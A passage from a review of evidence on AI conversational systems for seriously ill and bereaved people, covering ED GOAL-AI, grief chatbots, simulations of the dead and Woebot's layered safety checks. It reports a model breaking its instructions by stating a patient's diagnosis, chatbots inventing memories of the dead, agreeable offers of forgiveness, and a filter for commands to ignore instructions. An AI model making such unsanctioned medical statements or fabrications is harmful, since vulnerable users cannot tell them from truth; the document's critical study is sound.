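Even full results would leave some questions open. According to Syfrah (2016), another website that copies trial registrations, the researchers excluded anyone who was already in hospice, under the care of the palliative team or suicidal. Participants had to speak English, give their own consent, and see and hear well enough to use the tablet. Their clinicians only had to say that the patient's death within 12 months would not surprise them, so many participants may have been fairly well. Everyone also knew which group they were in, and people given an interesting new device may rate their lives a little higher because of it.

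The 2024 paper, by O'Leary, Paasche-Orlow and Bickmore, draws on interviews with 20 users of the counsellor. Its title begins "Something I Can Lean On", so at least some users seem to have found the counsellor supportive. Interviews are a good way to learn which parts people used and what annoyed them, but they can't show whether these 20 people would have felt worse without the counsellor. Studies of this kind also always miss people who died or became too ill to be interviewed, the people a palliative care tool is mainly meant for.

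### ED GOAL-AI and how it works

Rahman and colleagues built ED GOAL-AI for a much narrower purpose. It was designed to ask the most important questions of a serious illness conversation at the bedside in about five minutes. Nearly three quarters of older adults visit an emergency department in their last six months of life. A doctor there may have minutes to decide whether to put a breathless patient on a ventilator, without knowing if the patient would want it. The usual guide for a serious illness conversation often takes more than 20 minutes, but emergency clinicians spend about 16 minutes in direct contact with a patient.

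The patient speaks to a tablet, which shows no face or character. Software detects when the patient is talking, and a speech recognition program called Whisper turns the words into text. A language model uses this text and the conversation so far to write a reply, and a program called Kokoro reads it aloud. The team slowed the voice by 10% and made the software wait longer during pauses, to suit older patients. The model and the database of conversations run on local equipment because what a patient says about dying is sensitive medical information.

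The language model is a version of Qwen2.5 7B, which has about seven billion parameters, the adjustable numbers that determine what a model writes. It is small compared with the models behind ChatGPT, which makes local hosting practical. Rahman and colleagues fine-tuned it, or trained it further for this one task, on 500 synthetic conversations. They generated these from transcripts of real conversations and had clinical researchers check them. The synthetic conversations covered the order of the questions, ways of acknowledging an answer, and brief supportive replies to patients who became upset.

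The fine-tuning method, QLoRA, stores the original parameters in compressed form, leaves them unchanged, and trains only a small correction. If *W* is one of the model's large tables of numbers, the tuned model uses *W* + *BA*, where *B* has 16 columns and *A* has 16 rows. For a table of 3,000 by 3,000, this means training 96,000 numbers instead of nine million. The method needs few computing resources and works well for changing a model's usual behaviour. But the tuned model still contains what the original absorbed from its training text, including how doctors sound when they give a diagnosis.

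The system asks patients five questions: what a good day looks like for them, what they understand about their medical problems, what matters most to them in future care, whether they have told those closest to them what treatment they would accept if they became sicker, and what would be most important if time were short. It acknowledges each answer and, if the answer is vague or very brief, can ask for clarification up to twice.

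Rahman and colleagues used the system prompt, the standing instructions that the model receives in every conversation, to forbid any statement about prognosis, diagnosis or treatment. They also instructed the model to acknowledge any medical question and refer the patient to a clinician. Such instructions make a forbidden statement less likely, but they can't rule it out.

### Fifty-five conversations

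The team tested ED GOAL-AI with 55 patients, whose average age was 74. Of these, 49 completed the conversation, which lasted 4.5 minutes on average. Fifty-two of the 55 rated the system completely respectful, and 36 gave it the top rating for ease of conversation. According to the paper's summary, 46 patients (84%) found the system acceptable, but according to the results section, more than 90% gave positive ratings. The lower figure may count only those who chose the top rating.

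Four of the six unfinished conversations ended because of technical faults. In two, the system kept repeating a question, and in one the sound failed. In the fourth, the model made statements about the patient's diagnosis, despite explicit instructions never to do so. Smit Desai, one of the researchers, said in the Northeastern Global News article *This AI voice assistant could help critically ill patients in end-of-life care* that the invented reply was "not very nice" and that the team had to stop the conversation.

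All four faults occurred in the first 23 conversations. The team traced them to the model's cache, which stores intermediate calculations from the conversation so far. A fault there would easily explain a repeated question. It could also explain the diagnosis, if the model no longer had access to its instructions, though Rahman and colleagues don't explain how that happened. After they changed how the software managed the cache, they saw no more technical failures.

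That leaves at most 32 trouble-free conversations, so by the usual statistical estimate the true failure rate could still be as high as about 9%. That rate might be tolerable for a program that books appointments. Rahman and colleagues rightly call the diagnostic statement a boundary violation rather than an ordinary error, because a frightened patient in an emergency department has no way of knowing that a statement spoken calmly by a hospital tablet was made up.

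The system also sometimes handled emotion badly, even though the team had fine-tuned the model to respond well to distress. When seriously ill patients became tearful in several of the early conversations, it replied with phrases such as "I completely understand". Doctors learn to say something closer to "I can only imagine", because they do not completely understand what it is like to be dying, and a machine has even less claim to understand. Better fine-tuning examples would probably remove the phrase, but staff noticed it only because they were at the bedside.

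Patients rated how heard and understood they felt on a five-point scale, giving ED GOAL-AI an average of 4.25 and their own doctors 4.49. The difference was not statistically significant (p = .129), and the paper's abstract describes the ratings as comparable.

"Not significant" means only that a gap of this size could plausibly have arisen by chance, not that the two are equal. Calculations from the published figures suggest that the true difference could lie anywhere between a very small advantage for the machine and an advantage of about half a point for the doctors, which would be a lot on a scale where most people choose four or five. To show that the machine was about as good, the researchers would have had to decide beforehand how large a gap they could accept and recruit enough patients to rule out a larger one.

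The comparison is also uneven. Patients judged a five-minute conversation that had just ended and was only about what mattered to them, but they judged their doctors on everything they remembered, which might include long waits and bad news. No doctor asked them the same five questions. A member of the research staff stayed throughout to help with the tablet, and many people are polite about a project in front of someone who works on it. Some patients may also have felt less alone because of that person and credited the machine.

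The study's sample is also a limitation. Only 20 of the 55 patients qualified because of a serious illness such as heart failure or metastatic cancer. The other 35 qualified because they were at least 70. Most of the ratings therefore come from older people who happened to be in an emergency department, and a question about time becoming short may have been fairly abstract for them. The published averages combine all the patients, so readers can't tell whether the sickest liked the system as much as the rest did. Nearly nine in ten patients were White.

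Rahman and colleagues tested whether patients would accept and complete such a conversation, and most did. This is useful to know because many clinicians would have expected frightened old people to refuse. The study was not designed to measure whether the conversations helped patients, and without a control group it could not show that they did.

### The same conversation with a nurse

ED GOAL-AI is an adaptation of ED GOAL, in which nurses hold the conversation. Ouchi, Block and colleagues (2025) tested ED GOAL in a randomised trial, reported in *Serious Illness Conversations in the Emergency Department for Older Adults*. They assigned 141 patients at three Boston emergency departments to ED GOAL or usual care and followed them for six months. These patients were much sicker than those in the ED GOAL-AI study: 60% had metastatic cancer, compared with 16%.

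| | Usual care | ED GOAL with a nurse | p |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Patient's engagement in advance care planning after 1 month (1 to 5) | 3.32 | 3.37 | .58 |
| Patient discussed care preferences with a doctor | 7.0% | 17.1% | .07 |
| Values and goals in the medical record after 3 months | 9.9% | 24.3% | .03 |
| Values and goals in the medical record after 6 months | 12.7% | 31.4% | .008 |

The nurses made no difference to the main outcome, patients' engagement in advance care planning, but they made clinicians much more likely to write down what the patient wanted. This was a secondary outcome, so it deserves a little more caution. It is arguably more practical than a questionnaire score, though, because a doctor deciding about a ventilator at night can read a note. Even so, six months later, more than two thirds of the patients who had talked to a nurse had no such note in their records.

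Trained nurses, using a method they had refined over several years, changed the records but not the patients' own engagement, which is sobering for anyone who wants to automate the conversation. High ratings for ED GOAL-AI are therefore weak evidence that it would change anyone's care. The nurses also began by interviewing patients about their willingness to have the conversation, and afterwards they encouraged both the patient and the patient's usual doctor to take it up again. That encouragement may have contributed as much as the conversation to the notes in the records, but the ED GOAL-AI study tested only the conversation.

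A direct comparison would be fairly easy to arrange. The nurses in the human version also talked to patients through a tablet that research staff held, so a trial could keep the setting the same and change only whether patients talked to a nurse or an AI.

### People and uses that nobody has studied

No randomised trial of a conversational system for seriously ill people seems to have published results on whether patients fared better. The nearest published trials tested apps that do not converse. *Efficacy of the eHealth application Oncokompas* describes a Dutch trial in which 138 people with incurable cancer received an app for managing their own care, either at once or after three months. The app made no significant difference to their knowledge, skills and confidence in looking after themselves. I.M. Matters' *App for caregivers associated with better quality of life* (2025) describes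 a Chinese trial that gave an educational app to the family caregivers of housebound patients with terminal cancer. The patients' quality of life was better after two months, and the caregivers said that the app helped them to report symptoms more accurately. Neither trial is evidence about AI listeners, but they show that research of this kind is feasible with very ill people. The Chinese result also suggests that the relative may sometimes be a better user than the patient.

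Nobody has tested an AI listener with people in their last days. The Boston trial excluded hospice patients and required participants to be able to use a tablet, and ED GOAL-AI requires patients to follow five questions and answer aloud. Someone who is awake for a few minutes at a time may want a familiar voice or some music, and it is unclear whether any conversation would help.

The studies also lack people with delirium, a sudden confusion that comes and goes and is common close to death. Both projects took only patients who could consent for themselves, which rules out most people who are confused. The nurses' trial included patients with mild dementia and turned to caregivers when the dementia was more severe, but dementia is slower and steadier than delirium. A delirious patient may see or hear things that are not there, and a voice from a tablet could make this worse. That concern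 is reasonable, but there are no data for or against it yet.

The largest gap is in research on the long-term use of generative systems. Patients in the Boston trial had their companion for six months, but people had written all its lines. ED GOAL-AI composes its own replies, but each patient talked to it only once. Meanwhile, anyone with a phone can talk to ChatGPT about dying every night for as long as they like. Small studies are also likely to miss the failure that matters most here, a rare but dangerous reply. If such a reply occurred once in 200 conversations, it would probably not appear in a study of 55 patients who each talked to the system once, but a person who talked to it daily for six months could expect to hear it about once.

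## What studies with bereaved people have found

No trial of a generative system with bereaved people seems to have published results. Many trials have tested other kinds of grief support, and their results set a standard for a chatbot to meet. A few small studies have examined people who talked to chatbots about a death or to simulations of the dead.

### What helps grieving people

The fullest summary of the trials is *Care of Bereaved Persons* (Ahluwalia, Bandini and Maglione, 2026), a systematic review in the Annals of Internal Medicine. It covers 169 randomised trials that compared help for bereaved people, or people about to be bereaved, with usual care, no help or a different kind of help. Individual psychotherapy had the strongest support, with moderate-strength evidence that it reduces grief, depression and the symptoms of grief disorder. There was low-strength evidence that expert-led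 support groups and extra contact with health professionals may ease depression.

The evidence for treatments other than psychotherapy conflicted, showed no benefit or was too thin to judge. Epocrates' *Evidence supports psychotherapy for grief relief, but gaps remain* (2026) lists self-help, peer support and writing therapy in this group, which are the treatments an AI companion most resembles. A man who types to a chatbot about his wife's death is writing about his loss and using a form of self-help. The chatbot's replies make the exchange look a little like psychotherapy, but psychotherapy is a planned treatment from a trained person.

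Among human treatments, comfort alone seems to work less well than encouraging bereaved people to face their memories of the person who died. In *Reminiscence and grief resolution through online journalling*, Lee, Prigerson and colleagues (2025) cite trials in which therapies that did this worked better than supportive counselling. Most chatbots offer something closer to supportive counselling unless someone instructs them otherwise.

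Many of the trials in the Annals review had a substantial risk of bias, and only 15 included children. A psychiatrist who rated the review for other clinicians objected that it combined normal and pathological grief, and asked why normal grief should need treatment. That is a fair question about chatbots too. Most mourners recover without treatment, so it would be enough for a chatbot to make their bad nights easier without slowing their recovery. To test this, a trial would need to measure loneliness or sleep as well as grief.

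### Grief help without a human

A German trial of trauer@ktiv, a web programme for bereaved people aged 60 and over, comes closest to testing unsupervised machine help. The programme has eight modules based on cognitive behavioural therapy, which tries to change the thoughts and habits that prolong distress. Users work through it without a therapist, ideally at one module a week.

Welzel, Pabst and colleagues (2025), in *Testing the Efficacy of a Web-Based Intervention for Loss and Bereavement*, randomly assigned 177 people to either the web-based programme or an information brochure. All had symptoms of prolonged grief at least six months after a death. The brochure had eight chapters on grief, ways of coping and where to find professional help. Four months later, the researchers compared the grief scores of the 170 people still in the study, on a scale from 11 to 55.

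Grief eased in both groups, and the difference between them was 0.56 points (95% confidence interval −2.30 to 3.44), so a difference of more than about three and a half points in either direction is unlikely. The groups also showed no significant difference in depression or the other secondary outcomes. Users still rated the programme highly, and 61% completed at least five modules. Welzel and colleagues conclude that it is not suitable as a stand-alone treatment but might have a place alongside professional care.

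People can evidently like a grief programme and keep using it without recovering any faster than people who were sent a brochure. The 97% of users in the Empathy survey who reported a positive effect are therefore weak evidence of benefit. Studies with no comparison group can also mislead. Both groups here improved, so anyone who had followed only the trauer@ktiv users might have credited the programme with the decline in their grief.

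The trial can't establish how a chatbot would affect bereaved people. Trauer@ktiv takes users through prepared modules, whereas a chatbot responds to what they have just written, and this could make a large difference or none. The researchers also sensibly excluded anyone who was suicidal or could not name a doctor to contact in a crisis, but this removed some of the isolated people for whom the case for open access is strongest.

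A weaker study, of writing, found more hopeful results. Lee and colleagues asked bereaved adults in New York State to write in an online journal for at least 20 minutes a day for a week. Participants chose from 44 prompts and could address the dead person directly in response to some of them, for example by completing a sentence about their most treasured memory. Among the 96 who finished, the average grief score, on a scale from 10 to 50, fell from 24.9 to 21.2 after a week and 19.8 after a month.

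Half of these people had lost someone at least two years earlier, so one more month is unlikely to explain the whole fall. But the study had no control group, and people who volunteer for a study during a bad spell tend to score better later, whatever they do in between. Of the 137 people who enrolled, 41 withdrew or were lost to follow-up. Most participants were also below the threshold for prolonged grief disorder from the start, so the result is weak evidence about those who most need treatment.

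### People who have talked to chatbots about a death

Xygkou, Siriaraya and colleagues (2023), in *The "Conversation" about Loss*, interviewed ten mourners who had used chatbots, nine of them men and eight from the United States. The researchers identified seven ways people used the chatbots, including as a listener, a friend, a coach for their emotions, a romantic partner and a simulation of the person who had died. The study is now mainly of historical interest, because the participants mostly used the companion app Replika or Project December, a website for simulating people that ran on GPT-2 and GPT-3, which were much weaker than today's models.

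Xygkou later told Undark (2024) that most of the ten had talked to their chatbots for less than a year, as a "transitional stage" when grief was most intense. They knew they were talking to software and did not mind. This is mildly reassuring about dependence, but the researchers recruited participants through social media and chatbot forums, and someone ashamed of how much time he spent with a simulation of his wife might well not have volunteered.

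*Designing Conversations with the Dead* (Manning, Sullivan and colleagues, 2026) describes a study in Colorado in which 16 people tried two kinds of simulation in one session. One spoke as the dead person ("I love tulips"), and the other spoke about them ("Jenny's favourite flower was the tulip"). Each conversation lasted about 20 minutes, in the chat window of a Zoom call. A researcher copied the participant's messages into ChatGPT, checked and lightly edited the replies, and pasted them back, so each answer took 60 to 90 seconds. The participants met this researcher at the start and knew that the dead person was a simulation.

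The version that spoke as the dead person generally had the stronger effect. One woman said it gave her "the closure I needed so bad". Another, whose grandmother had once promised to visit her after death, thanked the simulation for keeping the promise. Some preferred the more distant version, including a woman who had lost her mother and found the first-person one "almost too real". People cared much more about tone than facts. One man's simulated stepfather got the background details right but greeted him in a way the stepfather never would have, and the man could not get back into the conversation.

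Many participants worried about the effects of regular use, usually on other people. One woman found the conversation deeply meaningful, but her brother was still asking how the dead person could have done this to him, and she feared he might become addicted to looking for an answer.

Nobody measured the participants' grief before or after the session, and nobody followed them up, so the woman's sense of closure may have lasted for years or until the next morning. The participants were also at fairly low risk. Ten of the 16 chose a grandparent, none chose a partner or a child, and only two of the deaths had happened within the past year. (The paper is careless about some of these details. It lists the woman who found closure as having lost a grandmother, then refers to her mother and later her sister.)

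In *Remember You*, a Chinese study of longer use, Li and Lan (2026) interviewed 26 people aged 17 to 40 who had talked to a simulation for at least a month, and in some cases for two years. Half had lost a grandparent, seven had lost a parent, one had lost a boyfriend, and a 17-year-old was talking to a dead celebrity. Seventeen had used Doubao, ByteDance's general-purpose chatbot, so most of these simulations did not come from a business that specialises in simulating the dead.

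The users put a lot of work into their simulations. They supplied stories and favourite phrases, left out family secrets and corrected replies that sounded wrong. One woman told her simulated father that he never used to talk to her like that. A man whose simulated uncle kept forgetting things decided this was normal at his uncle's age.

Most of the 26 users reported emotional relief. They could talk at any hour without wearing out their friends or being told it was time to move on, as one woman had been when she told a friend about her grandfather. Another called the simulation a crutch that could support her for a moment. But Li and Lan recruited on social media platforms where people discuss digital mourning and required at least a month's use. This excluded people who had tried a simulation once and found it horrible, as well as people who had never wanted one. Like the Colorado researchers,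 Li and Lan did not measure grief or compare the users with other mourners.

The systematic review *Digital grief technology to support bereavement* (Soh, Goh and colleagues, 2026) covers 30 articles on online therapy, support groups, memorial websites, virtual reality and generative chatbots. It reports reductions in grief and depression, but these benefits cannot be credited to all of the technologies. Evidence that online therapy reduces grief, for example, would not show whether chatbots do. The risks it lists include overreliance, emotional detachment, misrepresentation of the dead and loss of privacy.

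### How the same chatbot can help or harm

Many earlier theories of grief assumed that mourners had to detach from the dead person to recover. The theory of continuing bonds, which Klass, Silverman and Nickman set out in a 1996 book, treats a lasting relationship with the dead as a normal part of mourning. People keep photographs, talk at a graveside or ask themselves what their mother would have done. Grief therapists use this bond by asking clients to write to the dead person or imagine a conversation with them.

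Using a simulation of a dead person is like writing them a letter and getting an answer, which makes it both more powerful and more dangerous than a letter alone. A widow who imagines her husband's reply draws on what she knows of him, while a chatbot writes the reply from what she has told it and what husbands tend to say in its training text. Wanting such contact can be healthy or unhealthy, because longing for the dead person is an ordinary part of missing someone and also the core symptom of prolonged grief disorder.

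Simulations also let people say things they never said to the person who died. One of Li and Lan's participants had thought, while her grandmother was suffering, that her grandmother might be better off dead, and later felt guilty about it. She called the simulation. "It felt like she was forgiving me", she said, adding that she knew it was not real. This is probably the most persuasive benefit in the interviews, because guilt is hard to relieve when the only person who could forgive you is dead. In Lee and colleagues' journals, people who wrote more about regret and guilt also improved somewhat more between the first week and the end of the month.

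A chatbot made agreeable by its training will tell almost any user that they are forgiven, and some users may notice that such forgiveness means little. A simulation built faithfully from a harsh father's messages might refuse to forgive at all, which would be worse.

A third benefit, putting grief into words, doesn't require a simulation. Someone who writes about a death has to decide what happened, in what order, and which part hurts. A chatbot can help by asking a question when the writer stops. The journal study gives some evidence that writing helps, but nobody has shown that a chatbot's questions add to the benefit.

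The main dangers are avoiding the loss, becoming dependent and acquiring invented memories. Lee and colleagues cite several studies in which people who avoided reminders of the dead person fared worse. A simulation can allow a user to avoid facing the death, as she needs to, even while she spends hours with reminders of the person. A man in Li and Lan's study sent his simulated grandfather new photographs of their village and described this as continuing the relationship "as if the deceased were still alive".

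The interviews cannot show how common dependence is. Many users were wary of it, and one man said he was afraid of investing his feelings in a simulation of his friend and being hurt again. Li and Lan found that the chatbot's mistakes often reminded people to keep their distance. If so, better models may remove a useful safeguard, because they will make fewer such mistakes.

The dual process model, which the psychologists Margaret Stroebe and Henk Schut introduced in 1999, helps explain how one tool can have such different effects. They argued that bereaved people have to deal with the loss itself, which includes crying, remembering and taking in that the person is gone. They also have to deal with the life that goes on, which can mean learning to handle the money, finding new company or becoming a single parent. In healthy grieving, people move back and forth between the two and sometimes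 take a rest from both, but problems arise when they get stuck on one.

A widow might talk to a chatbot about her husband on Sunday evenings and ask it on Monday how to file a tax return that he always did. The chatbot is then helping her both to grieve and to take over the tasks he used to do. If she asks a simulation of him every night what to do about the house, she may neither take in his death nor learn to decide things for herself. Her neighbour may use an ordinary chatbot to go over the last day in hospital again and again, looking for the moment when someone could have saved him. Psychologists call this rumination. It resembles grief work, but Lee and colleagues describe a theory that it is a way of avoiding the loss, because endless questions about how things might have gone keep the person from facing the painful fact.

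The number of hours a person spends with a chatbot is therefore a poor guide to harm. Researchers would also need to know what the person uses it for, and whether they still do the other half of the work of grieving. Nobody has yet tested whether chatbots make moving between the two easier or harder. The model can help explain how they could do either, but it isn't evidence that they do.

### Memories that may never have happened

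One woman in the Chinese study showed her simulated grandmother an old photograph. The chatbot replied, as the grandmother, that it had been very windy that day and that she had told the girl to put on her scarf, but the girl had wrapped it round her grandmother's neck instead. The woman did not remember this, and told the researchers she could not tell whether she had forgotten a real event or the chatbot had made it up.

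The model almost certainly invented the windy day and the stubborn child. Its only information about the grandmother came from the woman, and these are the kind of details that fit an old family photograph. The woman could not check them because the only other person who would have known was dead.

In *Conversational AIs and Mnemonic Distortion* (November 2026), the Oxford philosopher Helena Ward argues that false statements from a simulation of a dead person can become part of a user's memory of that person. For example, some of what a woman later believes about her grandmother may come from the software. In the worst cases, Ward argues, the new material replaces what the user remembered before. She calls this danger mnemonic distortion. SmarterArticles' *The Dead Did Not Say That* (2026) gives a long account of the paper.

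Ward accepts that human memory is already unreliable. We rebuild our memories each time we recall them, and a brother's version of a family holiday can change our own. But Ward thinks that simulations carry a particular risk because they present true and invented statements in the same voice and style. Similarly, if most of a biography matches what you already know about a writer, you may believe the rest, even if the biographer made some of it up. Ward adds that people tend to overestimate the accuracy of language models, that they trust a source more when it responds to them, and that grief can impair their judgement.

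Some users say that they want only a feeling of closeness and don't care about information. Ward replies that they will get information anyway. A daughter who asks her simulated father about today's news forms a belief about what he would have thought, which a photograph could not have given her. Ward thinks the risk of this depends on how the simulation is designed. It could, for example, mark which lines come from the person's own letters.

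The argument is convincing about how the harm could happen, but it doesn't show how often the harm occurs. The woman with the scarf is an awkward example, since she noticed the problem and doubted the story. An interview wouldn't reveal a memory that had really been distorted, because the person would report it as her own. To detect it, researchers would have to record what people remember before they start using a simulation and ask them again months later.

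*Slip Through the Chat* (Pataranutaporn, Archiwaranguprok and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment with 180 participants on chatbots that slipped misinformation into a conversation. According to Hedrih (2026), in *Conversational AI can increase false memory formation by injecting slight misinformation*, the misinformation gave people more false memories and fewer correct ones. The participants were not mourners, and the researchers planted the errors on purpose. A bereaved person might resist a false story about her grandmother because she knew her so well, or accept it because she wants it to be true.

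Simulations can also distort memory by leaving things out. One woman said that she would gradually forget her father's stubborn and stern side because she did not want him to be like that. Lee and colleagues found that people who wrote more about the dead person's faults had milder grief, both before and after the week of writing. The correlations were modest, between −0.22 and −0.30, and the researchers tested about 60, so chance alone would produce around three significant results. People whose grief is already milder may also find it easier to remember such faults. Still, the finding is a reason to be wary of simulations that leave out the dead person's faults.

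### What carries over to an ordinary listener

Many bereaved people would never want a simulation of the dead person. They may only want to talk about that person to a neutral listener, an AI that does not imitate anyone. Most of the direct evidence concerns simulations, including both of the 2026 studies. Xygkou and colleagues included people who used a chatbot as a listener or friend, but their study had only ten participants in all.

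The practical advantages that users describe, such as privacy and company at night, should apply no matter whose voice the chatbot uses, as should the help with putting grief into words. The risks of rumination and of withdrawing from other people also apply, since anyone can go over the same thoughts with a chatbot for as long as they like.

A neutral AI listener probably can't give users the same sense of being forgiven, or can give only a weaker one. It can tell a granddaughter that her guilt is common and that wishing for an end to suffering is not a betrayal, but it can't answer as her grandmother. Because it doesn't speak as the person who died, it is also much less likely to plant false memories. It can still make mistakes, such as muddling what the user told it last week, but it doesn't claim to have been present at the events she remembers.

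This separation is hard to maintain in practice. In the Colorado study, several participants began calling the third-person version "grandma" or "grandpa" immediately after it had introduced itself as someone who would speak about their relative. No participant treated the first-person version as a mere narrator. Designers who want to avoid imitation therefore can't rely on third-person wording alone. The choice of product doesn't ensure the separation either, since 20 of Li and Lan's 26 participants had used a general-purpose chatbot, such as Doubao, DeepSeek or ChatGPT, which can act as a neutral listener or imitate a dead parent, depending on the user.

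### Trials of generative systems

In the best-known trial of a generative chatbot for mental health, researchers at Dartmouth College compared their chatbot, Therabot, with a waiting list. According to Psychiatric News' *Therapeutic Chatbot Shows Promise in Randomized Clinical Trial* (2025), Therabot reduced symptoms of depression, anxiety and disordered eating more than waiting did. The trial did not concern grief, but its results make it more plausible that a generative chatbot designed for treatment could help bereaved people, especially those who are also depressed.

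The Therabot trial does not show that such a system would reduce longing for a dead person, which is distinct from depression and may persist after depression has lifted. Therabot was also built as a treatment, so its results don't apply to ChatGPT or a companion app, let alone to a simulation of the dead. The trial compared it with a waiting list, which is fairly easy to outperform because people on one know they are getting no treatment. When Trauer@ktiv was compared with a brochure, it did no better.

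Two later trials, neither about bereavement, had mixed results. Kuta (2026) found somewhat better results for depression and anxiety with AI therapy than in the comparison group, but the differences were not significant. ReachMD's *Conversational AI Agent Eases Psychiatric Symptoms In Randomized Trial* (2026) describes a trial in which distressed university students who used a conversational AI for 12 weeks were less anxious at the end than those in face-to-face group therapy.

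One registered trial (NCT07589088) should provide more direct evidence. Researchers at Peking University plan to recruit 126 bereaved people aged 10 to 19 whose grief symptoms fall short of a disorder. Tundra Space's copy of the registry entry, *AI-GF-GNW on Prolonged Grief Reactions*, describes the design. Participants will write for at least 20 minutes in each of three sessions over six days. Two groups will follow the same instructions, writing first about the death and their feelings, then about its bad effects on them, and finally about any good ones. One of these groups will receive a language model's response as soon as they submit each piece, while the other will see only a confirmation that the submission was successful. A third group will write freely about the loss, without instructions or feedback.

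This is a good design because any difference between the two groups with the same instructions should be due to the AI's feedback. But with about 42 people in each group, the trial can reliably detect only a fairly large difference, of roughly 0.6 standard deviations, and a few paragraphs of feedback may well have a smaller effect. Participants cannot reply to the model, which protects young people from a conversation that goes wrong but means the trial will test feedback on their writing, not a companion they can talk to. As of the last registry update, in May 2026, recruitment had not begun, and the researchers expected to finish in May 2027.

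## Keeping the conversation within its role

An AI listener meant for company can step outside that role by estimating how long a patient has left, recommending a treatment, speaking with religious authority or agreeing with whatever the user already believes. *Curbside Chatbots* (2026), an audit of the mental health care that language models recommend, includes questions about psychotherapy after an uncomplicated bereavement. Some replies suggested grief-focused therapy, and one listed Complicated Grief Treatment, a specialist therapy. Such replies are defensible, but most mourners need no treatment, and a man who only wanted to talk about his late wife may conclude that something is wrong with him.

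### Scripted, generated or typed by staff

Besides scripted and generative systems, there is a third design, in which staff type the words that an animated character speaks.

| Source of the replies | What can go wrong | Who would notice |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A script | The user says something the writers did not foresee, and the reply does not fit | Clinicians can catch bad wording before release; after that, often only the user |
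| A language model within limits | A reply breaks a limit, or keeps every limit and is still false or tactless | Automatic checks catch some failures; the rest need a human reader |
| Staff, through an avatar | An operator types the wrong thing, or misses one patient while talking to another | The operator, if they recognise the mistake, or a nurse on the ward |

The best comparison of scripted and generated replies comes from outside end-of-life care. In *Safety and User Experience of a Generative Artificial Intelligence*, Campellone, Flom and colleagues (2025) tested two versions of Woebot, a self-help programme for mood and anxiety. In late 2023 they randomly assigned 160 adults to use either a generative version (81 people) or a rules-based one (79) for two weeks.

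Software screened all messages between participants and the language model. One classifier, a program that sorts text into categories, checked for signs that participants meant to harm themselves or others. It withheld those messages from the model and offered a list of helplines. Another flagged off-topic messages, including gibberish and commands to ignore earlier instructions, so that the software could direct the participant back to the question. The remaining messages went to the model with standing rules, such as not to diagnose or give medical advice. The software checked the format of each reply and searched it for banned words before showing it to the participant. A Microsoft filter also screened messages and replies for harmful content.

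Before the launch, testers posed as 42 invented users and saw no rule violations. After the trial, team members read all 2,207 generated replies and approved every one. No serious adverse events occurred, and no adverse events were related to the product. Users confirmed that the generative version had understood their problem 98% of the time, compared with 69% for the rules-based version, although the two groups were about equally satisfied.

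The trial shows that several layers of checks can keep even an old model to a very narrow task. Users described a problem, questioned a negative thought or listed things they were grateful for, and nobody was there to talk about dying. The team excluded people with a suicidal plan or intent. Woebot's maker paid for the trial that the reviewers worked on, and its employees ran it.

The reviewers' standard was also too narrow. When one user wrote only that they were feeling "hungover", the program replied that drinking too much "can mean having a good time and creating memories". The reviewers disliked this reply but passed it because it stayed on topic and contained no advice, diagnosis or offensive language. A promise that everything would be fine would also have passed. A widower who has started drinking needs a system that meets a higher standard.

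### A person behind the avatar

*A Protocol-Driven, Bedside Digital Conversational Agent to Support Nurse Teams* (Bott, 2019) describes a system that gave patients over 65 in a New York hospital a tablet showing an animated dog or cat. Remote staff watched and listened through the tablet and typed every reply the animal gave, which software read aloud. The software also guided the staff through set tasks, such as reminding a confused patient where he was or asking if he needed the toilet, and alerted the nurses by telephone to urgent problems.

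The study compared 41 patients on two avatar wards with 54 on a third ward, without randomisation. Loneliness, on a scale from 3 to 9, fell from 4.98 to 3.76 with the avatar and from 4.72 to 4.35 without it, a significant difference. Depression did not differ between the groups. Falls dropped by 82% on one avatar ward and rose by 86% on the control ward. They dropped by 33% on the other avatar ward, which got its avatars halfway through the measurement period. These are percentage changes for whole wards over three months, so a few falls could account for them.

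The fall in delirium is weak evidence that the avatar helped. In the avatar group, 12 of the 29 patients assessed at the start had delirium, compared with 1 of 40 at discharge. In the control group, the figures were 6 of 48 and 3 of 51. The avatar group started with far more delirium, which often clears as patients recover, and the two groups were nearly the same at discharge. Still, relatives could consent for confused patients, so this study included some of the people the Boston projects left out, and the talking animal did not obviously make them worse.

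Patients with the avatar received about an hour of attention a day, while research assistants visited the control patients for about 15 minutes. The loneliness result is therefore better evidence for human attention delivered through a tablet than for companionship from a machine. The chief executive of the company that sells the avatar co-wrote the study. An operator can talk to at most two patients at once, so this is the most expensive of the three designs to run at night, when many people want company.

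### What palliative clinicians teach about wording

Palliative clinicians teach one another how to speak to dying people, and much of their advice would suit an AI listener. The first step is to name the emotion. VitalTalk's *NURSE statements for articulating empathy* (2023), a guide for clinicians, suggests "It sounds like you are frustrated", and recommends naming the feeling a little less strongly than it appears. The guide also warns against suggesting that you understand everything, as ED GOAL-AI does when it says "I completely understand". Felber, Zambrano and colleagues (2024), in *How to talk about dying?*, similarly want staff to feel for dying people without feeling as they do.

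Clinicians also learn to be quiet. *Core Competencies for Serious Illness Conversations* (Pusa, Baxter and colleagues, 2024), a review of 53 articles, reports a rule of thumb that clinicians should speak less than half the time. *Silence in Conversations About Advancing Pediatric Cancer* records a silence of 26.7 seconds while a patient cried. A voice system would probably start talking long before that. Designers can make it wait, but a tablet that stays silent for half a minute may seem broken, so it should explain beforehand that it will wait. Typed conversation has no real silences, as a doctor complained in *PAL* (Sehgal, Zhu and colleagues, 2025), a study of a chatbot that plays a seriously ill patient for training. The nearest equivalent is a short reply with no question, which would also address the chaplains' complaint about long, prying replies.

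Another rule is to ask before informing. *Communicating with patients and families about illness progression and end of life* (Ekberg, Parry and colleagues, 2021) reviews 26 studies of recorded conversations. It recommends that clinicians find out what the patient thinks is happening before offering a view, so that they can take the patient's understanding into account. It also recommends being clear about uncertainty and not turning to something positive too soon, because doing so can end discussion of the subject.

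The advice to use the word "dying" needs more care. The model by Felber and colleagues describes the situation as dying within the next few days. For *Can ChatGPT Help General Practitioners Become Acquainted with Conversations About Dying?*, Prazeres (2025) had ChatGPT-4o follow the model's seven steps to write a scene in which a family doctor visits a daughter and her father, who is dying of pancreatic cancer. The simulated doctor spoke of "the final phase of this illness" and of helping the man to "pass peacefully", but never used the words "dying" or "death". The conversation also left out religion and culture, but Prazeres judged that it otherwise met almost all the recommendations.

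That judgement is generous. Prazeres credits the doctor with asking for the patient's own assessment first, but in the transcript the doctor tells the patient he may have only days left before asking how he feels about it. When the patient asks if he will suffer, the doctor assures him that the team will make sure he doesn't, which nobody can guarantee. ChatGPT wrote both sides of the conversation, and Prazeres ran it only once, so the case is an example of how a fluent reply can go wrong and can't be used to estimate how often this happens.

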